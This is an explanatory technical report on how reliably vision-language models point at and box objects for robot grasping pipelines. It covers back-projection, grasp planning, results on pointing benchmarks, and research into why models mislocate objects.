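# How reliably vision-language models locate objects for robots, and how their errors become failed grasps

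## How does a robot get from a sentence to a grasp?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Many VLMs can give image coordinates in their answers, so robot developers use them to find the object a person has asked for. The person gives an instruction, the model returns a position in the camera image, and other software converts that position into a location in space and moves a gripper there.

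Localisation means giving the position, in the image or in space, of the object an instruction refers to. Pointing is localisation by a single image coordinate. The software that uses this coordinate can't distinguish a wrong one from a right one, so the arm will usually carry on and close its fingers on the wrong object or on air.

Developers accept this because a VLM recognises objects from a free description, without training on each object. Older industrial vision systems match the image against a stored template or choose from a fixed list of classes. Google's developer documentation page *Spatial reasoning* includes a prompt for the object "that I need to remove to make room for my laptop", a description that no list of classes would contain. The model returns a single point.

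### The modular pipeline

Systems that use a VLM only to locate things are modular, meaning that each stage is a separate program with its own input and output. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboVista*, call modular design the dominant paradigm in field and service robotics, and give the cost and scarcity of training data as one reason it persists in areas such as surgery. Sui, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *From Grounding to Manipulation*, note that perception errors pass down the chain uncorrected, but that an engineer can inspect the detections. After a failed grasp, the engineer can check whether the error began with the point or box.

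In a simple example, a robot is told to "pick up the mug". A camera above the table points straight down. Its image is 640 by 480 pixels, and its focal length is 600 pixels, which means that an object as wide as its distance from the camera would span 600 pixels. The mug's rim is 0.8 m below the lens. At that distance, one pixel covers about 1.3 mm and the whole image covers roughly 85 by 64 cm. The mug is 65 mm wide without its handle, so it spans about 49 pixels. The gripper has two parallel fingers that open to 85 mm, which leaves 20 mm to spare, or 10 mm on each side if the gripper is centered over the mug.

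Real laboratories use much the same setup. For example, *GraspGen-X* (2026), a study of grasp prediction, includes tests with an industrial arm and one calibrated colour-and-depth camera overlooking the scene.

### Asking for a point

Google's *Gemini Robotics ER* documents a family of VLMs for robots, of which the current version, ER 2, dates from July 2026. A pointing request consists of an image and a few sentences of English. The sample prompt asks for at most ten items, each with an identifying name, and prescribes the form of the reply: JSON, a plain-text data format, with every point written as [y, x] on a scale from 0 to 1000. For a photograph of fruit, bread and bowls the reply has ten entries, among them this one:

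`{"point": [525, 429], "label": "lime"}`

The vertical coordinate comes first, and the scale is the same for every image size. In a 640 by 480 pixel image, the lime would be at column 275, row 252. The entry includes a position and a name, but no distance or measure of confidence. On request, the model instead returns boxes, each defined by four numbers for its edges, which show an object's rough extent as well as its position.

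Suppose the model answers [500, 600] for the mug. That point is at column 384, row 240, halfway down the image and somewhat right of centre.

### From the pixel to the gripper

Many systems next compute a mask, the set of image pixels that belong to one object. SAM 2, a widely used segmentation model, returns a mask when given a point or a box. Developers can skip this stage, but a single pixel gives little information for planning a grasp. In an image taken from above, for example, the pixel in the middle of a mug shows the bottom of the inside, several centimetres below the rim. *Training-free Suction Grasp Detection for Deformed Aseptic Cartons Using Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a typical arrangement for picking up crushed drinks cartons. A VLM returns a box for each carton, SAM 2 turns each box into a mask, and the software converts every pixel in the mask that has a valid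 depth reading into a point in space. The VLM has already identified what to grasp, so the system uses the shape of the resulting point cloud to choose where on the carton to place the suction cup.

A robot can get depth from a depth map, an image whose pixels hold distances from the camera. A depth camera produces one directly, and software can compute one from two ordinary images taken side by side. Some systems work without a depth map, and *RoMA* (2026) lists three substitutes: the known height of the table under the object, a second view from a camera on the wrist, or the robot's fingertips, which serve as a landmark in the image because the robot knows their position.

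A pixel, its depth and the camera's parameters together determine one point in space, and computing that point is called back-projection. For example, column 384, row 240 at a depth of 0.8 m gives a point 85 mm to the right of the camera's axis and 0.8 m below the lens. This position is in the camera frame, meaning it is measured from the camera, but the arm needs it measured from its own base. *Direct Action-Head Injection of A Grounded 3D Point* (2026) describes reading the depth at the target pixel, back-projecting, then applying the transform from camera to base. The transform comes from camera-to-robot calibration, also called hand-eye calibration, which measures the camera's position and rotation relative to the robot. A camera fixed over a table needs calibrating only once unless its mount moves. A camera on the wrist moves with the arm, so *VLM-DEWM* (2026), a system for manufacturing,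 combines the calibrated offset between hand and camera with the hand's current position, which is calculated from the joint angles.

The robot now has a point, but it needs a grasp pose, which is the position and orientation of the gripper at the moment it closes. A pose takes six numbers, and the point supplies only the three for position. For an upright mug and a gripper that comes straight down, the robot only has to choose how far to turn the wrist so that the fingers miss the handle. For a pair of scissors or a toy animal there are many more options, and developers commonly leave the choice to a neural network trained to propose grasps from point clouds. In the tests with the industrial arm, *GraspGen-X* passes the hundred best-scoring proposals to a motion planner, which rejects those that would cause a collision or that the arm cannot reach. Because one camera captures only one side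 of an object, *Single-View Shape Completion for Robotic Grasping in Clutter* (Kashyap, 2025) adds a stage that estimates the hidden surface first.

The VLM can also do part of this work. In *V2-STRep* (2026), it proposes three grasps, each with an anchor pixel and a cue for the direction in which the fingers should open. The software uses depth and calibration to convert these into poses, then adds a copy of each pose rotated by 180 degrees, for a total of up to six. A VLM used this way must get both the position and the direction right in the image.

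The last step is to plan the trajectory. The gripper first moves to a pre-grasp waypoint, because heading straight for the grasp pose might knock the mug over. *BiDexGrasp* (2026) defines this waypoint as the grasp pose moved back by a fixed distance along the direction of approach. From there the gripper advances in a straight line, closes, and lifts. PickNik's *pick and place using mtc*, a manual for commercial motion-planning software, uses a straight approach of 10 cm and computes it backwards from the grasp pose. MoveIt's *Pick and Place*, a tutorial for the open-source counterpart, allows 3 to 10 cm. Because the software derives the waypoint and the approach from the grasp pose, an error in the point shifts the whole manoeuvre sideways.

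### A complete system

*TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines all of these stages using existing parts and no robot training data. Its main set-up has a stereo camera on the wrist and a Robotiq 2F-85, a common two-finger gripper with the same 85 mm opening as in the mug example. The robot takes one pair of images. An earlier Gemini Robotics-ER model, version 1.5, receives the instruction and returns labelled boxes and a symbolic goal, such as "crackers on tray". SAM 2 makes the masks. In parallel, one network computes the depth map and another, M2T2, proposes grasps for the whole scene without linking them to particular objects. The software then assigns each grasp to the nearest object, a planner searches for a sequence of collision-free movements, and a controller drives the arm along them, typically to within 5 mm.

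The VLM answers one query in this process. In one scene, the instruction is to serve peanut butter crackers on each tray, and the table also holds Goldfish crackers, Cheez-Its and nuts. The VLM has to pick out the two packets of peanut butter crackers. Its bounding boxes determine which grasps the planner considers for the task, but it does not contribute to the depth map or the shape of the grasps.

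In Google's much simpler *Task orchestration* tutorial, the model controls a mock robot through two functions, one that moves the arm and one that opens or closes the gripper. To pick up a blue block, the model calls these functions to open the gripper, move the arm above the block, lower it, close the gripper and raise the arm. The coordinates are only positions in the image plane, and height has two settings, "high above table" and "down at table level". To run this on a real arm, a developer has to supply the depth and the calibration.

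### Two kinds of wrong answer

A referent error occurs when the model locates the wrong object, or one that is not there. If the target is the mug, a point in the middle of the sugar bowl next to it is a referent error. Sui and colleagues found that GroundingDINO, a small text-prompted detector popular in modular pipelines, constantly labelled a screwdriver as a marker. A precision error occurs when the model locates the right object but places the point or box badly. A point on the mug's handle, or 15 pixels (20 mm) from the mug's centre, is a precision error.

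Google warns that its models can hallucinate, especially when the prompt is ambiguous, and advises developers to write specific prompts. For high-precision tasks, it recommends asking the model several times and averaging the answers, which reduces the scatter. Averaging helps only if all the answers refer to the same object. If there are two mugs on the table and the instruction fits both, half the points may fall on each mug, and their average would then be a point on the bare table between them.

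A mask changes how much a precision error matters. If the model points 15 pixels off centre, the point still lies on the mug, and a segmentation model that selects the whole mug from that point removes the error. At 30 pixels off centre, on a side without the handle, the point lies on the table. The segmentation model may then select the table, which would make a slightly larger precision error as bad as a referent error. Without a mask, the software carries the full error into the target position.

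### Looking once and looking again

Whether a robot can correct a wrong point depends on what it does after its first look. In open-loop execution, it carries out a planned motion without looking again, while in closed-loop execution it takes new observations along the way and adjusts. Shen and colleagues deliberately chose open-loop execution, so their robot observes the scene once, plans the full trajectory and follows it to the end, even if the object has moved or slipped in the meantime. *Self-Calibrating Vision-Agent-Action* (2026) describes another modular system with a VLM front end, but this one uses feedback to steer the arm, checks whether the object has arrived and can try again if it has not.

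Feedback is useful only if it reflects what actually happened. The mock robot in the Google tutorial returns "success" after every command, and the model's final output says that the block is in the bowl. This is harmless in a demonstration, but on a real arm the same code would produce the same output even if the gripper were empty.

The main alternative to the modular pipeline is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and an instruction and outputs robot motion directly. According to Kadam and Parsa's *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), developers make one by training an existing VLM further on recordings of robots at work until it produces actions. Parada (2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest VLA in November, in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. A VLA normally runs in a closed loop. In the loop that *rMuscle* (2026) describes, the robot records images and its joint angles,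 the model computes a short series of movements called an action chunk, the robot executes the chunk, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. The robot still moves without new images during each chunk, but for a much shorter time than under a full open-loop plan.

No stage of a typical VLA outputs a point. If the gripper closes beside the mug, there is no coordinate to compare with the mug's true position, so it is hard to tell whether the model mistook the object or moved badly. Some designs are exceptions. Kadam and Parsa describe models that write out bounding boxes before they act, and others in which one network draws a path in the image for a second network to follow.

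Developers also combine the two approaches. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents the VLM as a high-level planner that hands motor execution to a VLA or calls functions the developer has written. The documentation suggests passing the model's points directly to either the VLA or those functions.

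## How accurately do current models point at objects?

The later stages of a modular pipeline use the VLM's answer without checking it, so developers need to know how often that answer is right. Several research groups have built tests to measure this. Annotators outline the correct object, or the correct part of it, in a set of photographs. The model receives a photograph and a question, and its point counts as correct if it falls inside the outline.

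### What counts as a correct point

This method, point-in-mask scoring, is simple to apply, but its results are only loosely related to grasping. The mug in the earlier example spans 49 pixels. A point 20 pixels from its centre is still on the mug and gets full marks, but a gripper that went straight to that point would be 27 mm off centre, when it has only 10 mm of clearance on each side. A point 26 pixels from the centre, on the side without the handle, misses the rim by a pixel or two and scores zero, the same as a point on the sugar bowl. If a model scores 80%, the other 20% may be referent errors, precision errors or a mixture, and many of the points counted as correct may be poor places to put a gripper.

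The score also leaves out the physical size of the error, which depends on how far away the object is. Ten pixels correspond to 13 mm when the mug is 0.8 m from the lens and 27 mm at 1.6 m. *Point-It-Out* (2025), a benchmark for robot-related pointing, uses only pixel coordinates. Its stated reasons are that pointing in two dimensions is a proxy that takes fewer resources to test than the full task, and that it separates the model's reasoning from the control of the arm.

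Boxes need a different measure, intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the model's box and the reference box divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1, boxes that don't overlap score 0, and a common pass mark is 0.5, which is lenient for a gripper. Suppose the reference box around the mug, without its handle, is a square 49 pixels wide, and the model returns a box of the same size but shifted to one side. The IoU falls to 0.5 only when the shift reaches about 16 pixels, or 22 mm. That is more than twice the gripper's spare room on each side, so a box that passes can still lead to a failed grasp unless a mask corrects the position.

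Some instructions, such as "point to all the cups", have several correct answers. Precision is the share of the model's points that land on a cup, and recall is the share of cups that receive a point. F1 combines the two into a single number that is high only if both are high.

### Point-Bench and PixMo-Points

*MolmoPoint Better Pointing for VLMs with Grounding Tokens* (Clark, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two of the main benchmarks. Most of the team works at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. Their model, MolmoPoint-8B, selects a patch of the image instead of writing out coordinates. It has about 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

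Point-Bench has five categories: spatial relations, reasoning, counting, affordance and steerability. Affordance covers the part of an object to act on, such as a handle, and steerability covers questions that build on a position the user supplies. The overall score is the unweighted average of the five category scores. MolmoPoint's developer reported its score, while most of the other scores come from the benchmark's public leaderboard.

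| | Average | Affordance | Counting | Reasoning | Spatial | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 89.1 | 92.3 | 95.6 | 87.8 | 83.6 | 86.3 |
| MolmoPoint-8B | 70.7 | 85.9 | 74.5 | 77.2 | 76.9 | 39.0 |
| Molmo2-8B | 68.7 | 84.8 | 71.4 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 44.5 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 67.1 | 69.7 | 68.5 | 60.1 | 69.7 | 67.5 |
| Molmo-72B | 63.8 | 87.9 | 54.6 | 69.4 | 70.3 | 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 72.7 | 59.2 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 41.0 |
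| Qwen3-VL | 58.5 | 81.3 | 61.2 | 60.6 | 65.6 | 23.5 |

People miss the reference outline on roughly one question in nine, so a score of 100 is not a realistic target. MolmoPoint-8B scores 18.4 points lower than people, and steerability accounts for about half of that gap. On affordance and spatial relations, which matter more for picking things up, the gap is 6 to 7 points.

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, the model that finds objects for TiPToP, has the best steerability score of any model in the table but scores 23 points below people on affordance. That gap probably overstates the problem for TiPToP, which uses the model to draw boxes around whole objects and another network to choose the grasp.

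Counting is a weak point for all of these models. Clark and colleagues observed that MolmoPoint-8B is sometimes off by one when a scene contains many similar objects, and in one of their examples it misses a plate. This is harmless if the robot needs just one plate and any will do, but a robot clearing the table would leave the missed plate behind.

The models differ much more on PixMo-Points, the second benchmark. MolmoPoint-8B has an F1 of 89.2, Gemini 3 Pro 77.8 and GPT-5.2 31.6. GPT-5.2 had a precision of 32.9 and a recall of 31.0, so about two thirds of its points were wrong and it missed about two thirds of the targets. Clark and colleagues, who developed MolmoPoint-8B, also ran the tests of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL.

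### Why the rankings differ

A Point-Bench average depends heavily on the mix of categories. Without the steerability category, MolmoPoint-8B's lead over Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 grows from 3.6 points to 11.6. Molmo-72B, an older Ai2 model, is 3.3 points behind the Gemini model in the full average but more than three points ahead when steerability is excluded. A developer whose robot never receives a position from the user would have reason to prefer the ranking without steerability.

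Scores also depend on how familiar a model is with the kind of data being tested. Ai2 originally collected PixMo-Points as a large training set for its own models, so the benchmark favors the Molmo family. Qwen3-VL trails Molmo2-8B by 10 points on Point-Bench, but its 8-billion-parameter version trails by 32 on PixMo-Points. Familiarity probably explains some of the wider gap, though it is unlikely to explain all of it.

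The phrasing of a request can also change the result. MolmoPoint-8B's training data contain many descriptions of things to point at but no instructions paired with points. When Clark and colleagues gave the model instructions for operating a computer screen, it sometimes didn't point at all, so they had to constrain its output to exactly one point. People usually give robots instructions, so a developer using such a model might first have to turn "hand me something to cut this with" into "scissors".

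The answer format also affects measured accuracy. *Point-It-Out* notes that most general VLMs can produce both points and boxes but are much better at one than the other. The original Molmo is good at points and poor at boxes, while GPT-4o is better with boxes. A test that accepts only points will therefore underrate some models that could locate the object well with a box.

A small change in training can raise a model's score on one benchmark and lower it on another. MolmoPoint normally lists its points in a fixed order across the image. When Clark and colleagues removed that rule in a smaller training run, the Point-Bench average rose from 67.8 to 71.2, while F1 on PixMo-Points fell from 85.2 to 83.6. The Point-Bench gain is larger than the gap between MolmoPoint-8B and Molmo2-8B on that benchmark, so a lead of two or three points on one benchmark is weak evidence that a model is better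 at pointing in general.

### Models released since April 2026

Google has updated its robotics VLM twice since version 1.5. In *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, Graesser and Xu (2026) describe pointing as the foundation of the model's spatial reasoning and include a bar chart in which version 1.6 scores higher than both its predecessor and Gemini 3.0 Flash. In their example, a photograph of tools, version 1.6 finds the two hammers, the scissors, the paintbrush and six pairs of pliers, and gives no point for a wheelbarrow or a drill, neither of which is in the picture. Version 1.5 miscounts the hammers and paintbrushes, misses the scissors and points to a wheelbarrow.

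The invented wheelbarrow is a referent error, and a benchmark in which every question has an answer would not reveal it. But one photograph chosen by the developer does not show how often version 1.6 still makes this mistake.

The announcement gives firmer numbers for reading instruments such as pressure gauges, where the model can use points to locate the needle and the marks on the scale. Version 1.5 succeeded 23% of the time and version 1.6 succeeded 86% of the time, or 93% when it could also zoom in and run code. These are again Google's own measurements, and reading a gauge takes several skills besides pointing.

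For ER 2, released in July, Hansen and Xu mainly report results on timing. They say the model identifies which fifth of a task a video frame belongs to with 57.4% accuracy. When it has to find the moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, its accuracy is 91.3% and its average error is 0.96 seconds. For spatial ability, they cite benchmarks on detecting success or failure, reading instruments and answering questions about images. None of these three measures pointing directly, so the announcement gives developers little evidence of whether ER 2 points more accurately than ER 1.6.

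More comparable numbers came in December, when *Molmo 3* (Wiggers, 2026) announced Ai2's newest family of open models. The models have 4 or 8 billion parameters and add depth, surface direction and 3D boxes to the earlier models' pointing. *Ai2、3D理解・グラウンディング特化のオープンVLM「Molmo 3」を公開* (Local Model Watch, 2026) collects Ai2's figures, including several for the leading closed models. Ai2 measured all the scores below itself, and a dash marks a missing figure.

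| Test | What it measures | Molmo 3 8B | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixMoPoints-Eval2 | Pointing in one image (F1) | 86.8 | 83.4 | 89.0 |
| CrossPoint | Finding the same point in another view | 90.1 | – | 92.2 |
| 2D MVP-Eval | The same, plus whether the point is visible | 83.0 | 68.2 | 63.7 |
| Depth-Eval | Distance from the camera | 83.0 | – | 62.0 |
| Distance-Eval | Distance between two points | 76.0 | 55.2 | 58.3 |

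In single images, the three models are now within six points of one another, and Google's general-purpose model beats Ai2's specialist on a test in the PixMo line. OpenAI's models seem to have improved a great deal, from an F1 of 31.6 for GPT-5.2 on PixMo-Points to 83.4 for GPT-6 Astra on PixMoPoints-Eval2. The newer test's name suggests a revised version, so the difference between the two scores is not an exact measure of progress. But OpenAI's models are worth retesting for pointing if they were rejected because of the GPT-5.2 result.

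Results for matching points across several views are harder to interpret. Many robots have one camera over the table and another on the wrist, so a model that can find the same spot in both images would be useful. Gemini 4 Argon is slightly ahead of Molmo 3 on CrossPoint but far behind it on 2D MVP-Eval. 2D MVP-Eval also tests whether the model can tell if the point is visible from the other camera, which may account for part of the difference. 智东西's *8B模型，11项视觉能力超GPT-6 Astra，化身看猫神器* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Molmo 3 looks for a grey cat in three views of a room. It marks the cat in two views and answers "not visible" for the third, where something blocks the cat. A model that can't recognize when an object is hidden might point at whatever is in front of it.

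Molmo 3's largest leads are in depth and distance, but these tests count an estimate as correct if it is within a factor of 1.25 of the reference value. For the mug rim at 0.8 m, any answer between 0.64 m and 1 m would pass. A gripper that relied on such an estimate could stop 16 cm above the rim or try to push 20 cm below it. The scores show that Molmo 3 estimates the layout of a scene better than its competitors, but not that it could replace a depth camera.

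智东西 also reports that Molmo 3 8B beats GPT-6 Astra in 11 of the 13 abilities that Ai2 compared. Ai2 selected those abilities and built 11 new benchmarks for the release, so the count partly reflects what Ai2 set out to improve. Molmo 3 8B does less well on an older segmentation test, where it scores 84.0 and the specialised model SAM 3 scores 92.2.

One of the new training sets, DoPoints, comes closer to grasping than ordinary pointing data. Its 552 annotators marked about 141,000 points that show where to act on an object and in which direction to move, such as where to hold a toilet brush and which way to scrub. A model trained on these human annotations scored 74.0 for the direction of movement, compared with 50.5 for a model trained on machine-made annotations.

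### Tests closer to manipulation

Robots need answers to questions that ordinary pointing tests rarely include. Where2Place has 231 tasks in which the model must find free space to put something down. RefSpatial-Bench has 200 tasks on locating and placing objects according to their spatial relations. Both accept points as answers. *Point-It-Out* takes some of its images from Where2Place and adds images of kitchens, streets and robot workspaces. Its roughly 600 questions are divided into three stages.

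The first stage has about 230 questions that name the object or part to find, such as the handle of the left cup. In the second stage, with about 270 questions, the model must work out the target from a task. Given "open the top drawer", for example, it must find the drawer and then the part to pull. The third stage has 100 questions that require the model to draw a path across the image, such as the movement of a sponge wiping a table. Human annotators outlined the correct answers for the first two stages. These stages are scored with a version of intersection over union (IoU) that allows for the difficulty of covering an irregular shape with a rectangle, because simply checking whether a point falls inside the outline would favour models that answer in points. For the third stage, people and a language model rated the paths from 1 to 5.

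Every model did worse on the second stage than on the first. Parts of objects were hard to locate even when the question named them. Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo, two of the best models overall, both scored below 0.5 on parts. Molmo was the best model on affordance, but it scored below 0.4. The version tested, Molmo-7B-D, scores 82.8 in the affordance category of Point-Bench. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because Point-Bench measures the share of correct points and *Point-It-Out* measures overlap, and their images and questions also differ. Still, the Point-Bench score alone would suggest that the model nearly always finds the right place to grasp an object, and the *Point-It-Out* results give good reason to doubt that.

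The order changed in the third stage, where Gemini 2.5 Pro received nearly 4 out of 5 for its paths, while Molmo and Qwen2.5-VL did poorly. *Point-It-Out* therefore recommends models that are strong in the first two stages for simple picking and placing from points. Its ranking is out of date, since all of its models date from 2025 or earlier. The single-image scores for Molmo 3 and its competitors don't show whether newer models have closed the gap between whole objects and parts.

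*Spatially Grounded Long-Horizon Task Planning in the Wild* (Jung, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests pointing as part of a plan. Its benchmark, GroundedPlanBench, uses 308 real scenes from DROID, a large collection of robot recordings. The model receives one image and an instruction, and returns a complete list of actions, limited to grasping, placing, opening and closing. It gives a box for each object to grasp, open or close, and a point for each place to put something.

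A grasp and the placement that follows it count as one step. The step is correct if the grasp box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the reference and the placement point lies inside the reference box. A task succeeds only if every step is correct. The 1,009 test episodes have plans of 1 to 4 actions (short), 5 to 8 (medium) or 9 to 26 (long). Explicit instructions state what to do, while implicit ones make a general request such as "tidy up the table". The table gives the percentage of tasks that succeeded.

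| | Short, explicit | Long, explicit | Short, implicit | Long, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.2 | 42.7 | 57.1 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 42.9 | 14.0 | 23.8 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 with Embodied-R1 | 41.8 | 8.4 | 31.0 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 3.4 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Comparing the two GPT-5.2 rows separates planning from pointing fairly well. When GPT-5.2 supplied its own coordinates, it almost always failed, with 3.4% success on short explicit tasks. When it wrote the plan in words and Embodied-R1, a VLM trained for pointing, found the positions, success on those tasks rose to 41.8%. This agrees with GPT-5.2's low F1 on PixMo-Points, and neither Google nor OpenAI took part in this measurement.

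However, splitting the work between two models can fail when the written plan describes an object too vaguely for the second model to find it. In one scene with several identical napkins, the pointing model could not match each step of the plan to the right napkin.

Under explicit instructions, Gemini 3 Flash gets about three quarters of the steps right in both short and long plans. Its success rate on whole plans still drops from 67.2% for short plans to 42.7% for long ones, because a long plan has more steps that can fail. The drop would be steeper if errors were independent. A plan of nine actions has about five scored steps, and at 75% each, all five would succeed only 24% of the time. The errors must therefore cluster, with some scenes entirely right and others wrong in several places.

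Jung and colleagues also tested their plans on a real robot arm, using a calibrated colour-and-depth camera and the same back-projection as in the mug example. On ten tasks, Qwen3-VL-32B succeeded 10% of the time. After additional training on 43,000 examples that the team had extracted automatically from robot videos, it succeeded 70% of the time, and its share of correct actions rose from 48.3% to 93.3%. The examples taught the model which actions to take as well as where to take them, so better pointing accounts for only part of the gain. Ten tasks are too few to estimate how large that part is.

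## Why do models point at the wrong place?

A benchmark score gives the share of wrong points but not their cause. To find a cause, researchers change one part of the model or its input, keep the rest fixed and compare the answers. They have done this more often for precision errors than for referent errors. The main suspected causes of precision errors are how a model divides up an image and how it writes down a position.

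### From pixels to tokens

A typical VLM has three parts. An image encoder cuts the picture into small squares called patches and computes an embedding, a list of numbers, for each one. A small network called the connector converts the embeddings into tokens, the units a language model processes, and often merges neighbouring patches to save computation. The language model then processes the image tokens together with the instruction.

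In Molmo2 (Clark et al.), each patch covers 14 by 14 pixels and the connector pools four patches into one token, so a token covers 28 by 28 pixels. Suppose the model receives the 640 by 480 pixel image from the mug example at its original size. At the depth of the mug's rim, a token covers about 37 mm on each side, and the whole mug is less than two tokens wide. If the model could only choose a token, and the software aimed at its center, the gripper could end up 14 pixels (19 mm) off in each direction, which is almost twice the spare room it has.

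Models can locate points more finely than one token, because an embedding can hold some information about where an edge lies inside the square, and a written coordinate can take any value. On Google's scale from 0 to 1000, one step across this image is 0.64 pixels, or less than a millimetre at the rim. That is much finer than the gripper needs, so the difficulty is getting the model to write the right number.

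### Coordinates written as text

Most VLMs write coordinates as ordinary text, one token at a time. The digits "429" have no built-in link to any part of the picture, so the model has to learn from examples which numbers correspond to which image tokens. The model also receives the image tokens as a single sequence, although the picture has two dimensions.

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, trained a simple classifier at each layer of two open model families, LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5, to predict a token's position in the image from its embedding. This worked in the early layers of the image encoder but largely failed in the last ones. It also worked poorly at the start of the language model, then improved quickly, peaking at layer 7 in InternVL and at layers 12 and 13 in the two LLaVA models. The output of the connector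 between the encoder and the language model still had strong signals for the four corners of the image, and Schaumlöffel and colleagues think the language model uses these to infer where each row of the grid of image tokens ends. The coordinates a model writes therefore depend on a grid that the language model has mostly had to rebuild.

MolmoPoint-8B points by producing three special tokens in a row, each of which narrows down the position. It doesn't convert the position into digits.

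The patch token selects one of the image tokens. The model computes a query, a list of 512 numbers, from its internal state at that moment, and a key of the same length from each image token. It scores each image token by taking the dot product of its key with the query and dividing by the square root of 512, then selects the token with the highest score. If an image token already represents the rim of a mug, the model only has to produce a query that matches its key.

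The subpatch token selects one of the four patches that the connector pooled into that image token. The scoring is the same, except that the keys come straight from the image encoder, before pooling. The location token then picks one of nine positions in a 3 by 3 grid within the patch. Each position is about 4.7 pixels across, or 6 mm at the mug's rim. If all three choices are right, the predicted point is at most about 3 mm off in each direction, well within the gripper's 10 mm tolerance.

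Two other parts help when the answer is a list of points. A rotary embedding makes each score depend on how far the candidate is from the previous choice, which helps the model keep its points in order. A "no more points" option lets the model stop when even the best match is poor, rather than having to place a point every time it produces a patch token. In smaller training runs by Clark and colleagues, removing the rotary embedding lowered scores on both image benchmarks by less than one point. Removing the "no more points" option lowered the Point-Bench score by 1.2 points and raised the share of video answers with far too many points (more than ten, and at least twice the correct number) from 3.6% to 10.3%.

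Comparing MolmoPoint-8B with Molmo2-8B is a fairly good test of how much the output method itself matters, because the two models share most of their training, although batch size, number of steps and data mix also changed a little. Further evidence comes from computer screens, where the targets are often tiny icons. The team trained a text-coordinate model and a grounding-token model on the same synthetic screenshots. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the text version scored 52.3 and the token version scored 60.2. On two other screen tests, the gap was 4 to 5 points.

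The difference was much larger when the image resolution changed after training. These models receive large images as a set of crops, and more crops preserve more detail but produce more tokens. With 64 crops at test time, the models that write coordinates as text fell below 10%. MolmoPoint-8B improved on ScreenSpot-Pro from 36.4 to 39.4, and the version trained for screens improved from 60.2 to 61.1.

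Clark and colleagues presume that the text models could not map the larger number of patches to coordinates. This fits with Schaumlöffel and colleagues' finding, since a model that infers the grid from the sequence of tokens could easily go wrong when the grid changes size. But Clark and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the experiment does not rule out others. Whatever the cause, a developer who changes the resolution or cropping of a robot's images should retest the model's pointing, even if the new images are sharper.

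Grounding tokens also make pointing easier to learn. With 8,192 training examples from a full set of nearly half a million, the model that used grounding tokens scored 20 points higher than the one that wrote its answers as text. With very few examples it scored lower, probably because its new parameters had to be trained from scratch.

A better output method should help less when the hard part is deciding which object the user means, but the evidence on this is mixed. MolmoPoint-8B scored lower than Molmo2-8B (68.8 vs. 70.8) on ReasonVOS, a video test that requires reasoning about what the question refers to. But it scored almost six points higher than Molmo2-8B on the reasoning questions of Point-Bench.

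### What the language model receives

No output method can recover details that never reach the language model. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined the connectors of LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL in *Lost in Embeddings*. A connector converts image patches into tokens for the language model. Given 576 patches, LLaVA's connector produces 576 tokens, Qwen2.5-VL's produces 144 and Idefics2's produces 64.

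The team trained separate networks to reconstruct the encoder's embeddings from the connector's output, and treated poor reconstruction as a sign of lost detail. They then compared the reconstruction loss with the accuracy of the models' answers to questions about photographs taken by blind and low-vision people. Annotators had marked the part of each photograph that contains the answer. LLaVA was less accurate when the loss was high in that part, but not when it was high elsewhere. Idefics2 was less accurate when the loss was high anywhere, and Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relationship.

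These are correlations, and the tasks were answering questions, writing captions and finding similar images, so the link to pointing is indirect. Li, Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that a poor reconstruction may mean the reconstruction network learned badly, not that the connector lost information. The Qwen result is another reason for caution, because it suggests that a connector can rearrange information a great deal without making it less useful. Qwen's connector changed nearly 90% of the images' nearest neighbours, yet the share of searches for similar bird photographs with at least one match in the top five results rose from 12% before the connector to 26% after it.

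For each of 2,248 objects in everyday photographs, Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced the tokens covering the object with an average embedding and asked the model for a bounding box. InternVL's localisation score, which averages the share of correct boxes at three IoU thresholds, fell from 72.6 to 11.3. Replacing a similar number of random tokens lowered the score by only one or two points.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also copied tokens from inside the object into the area around it, and the predicted box grew to match. The models seem to draw the box around whatever region contains the object's features. Shuffling the tokens inside the region hardly changed LLaVA's score, but it cut the score of InternVL, the newer and more accurate model, almost in half, from 72.6 to 37.7. The researchers' conclusion that the arrangement of these tokens is largely irrelevant is therefore too broad.

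This mechanism could cause a precision error when a second mug touches the first. The second mug's tokens have much the same features, so the box may stretch to include both mugs, and its centre would then lie between them. The experiment makes this plausible but did not test it, because its photographs contained only one object of the requested kind.

Removing an object's tokens lowered the localisation score most for small objects. InternVL receives a reduced copy of the whole image and several more detailed crops. Removing the object's tokens from the reduced copy alone lowered the score by 64.8 points for small objects and 26.1 for large ones. Removing them from the crops alone lowered it by 54.3 points for small objects and did not lower it for large ones. The reduced copy is 448 pixels wide and has 16 tokens per row, so the mug in the example would be little more than one token wide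 in it.

### Similar, hidden and tiny objects

A model can place a box accurately around the wrong mug. Another experiment by Schaumlöffel and colleagues suggests how this happens. They switched off the attention heads (the components that pass information between tokens) that mattered most for naming objects. Localisation then got much worse, even though it depends mainly on a largely different set of heads. They infer that the model first identifies the object and then works out its extent. If it identifies the wrong object, the second step can work normally and still give the robot a bad target.

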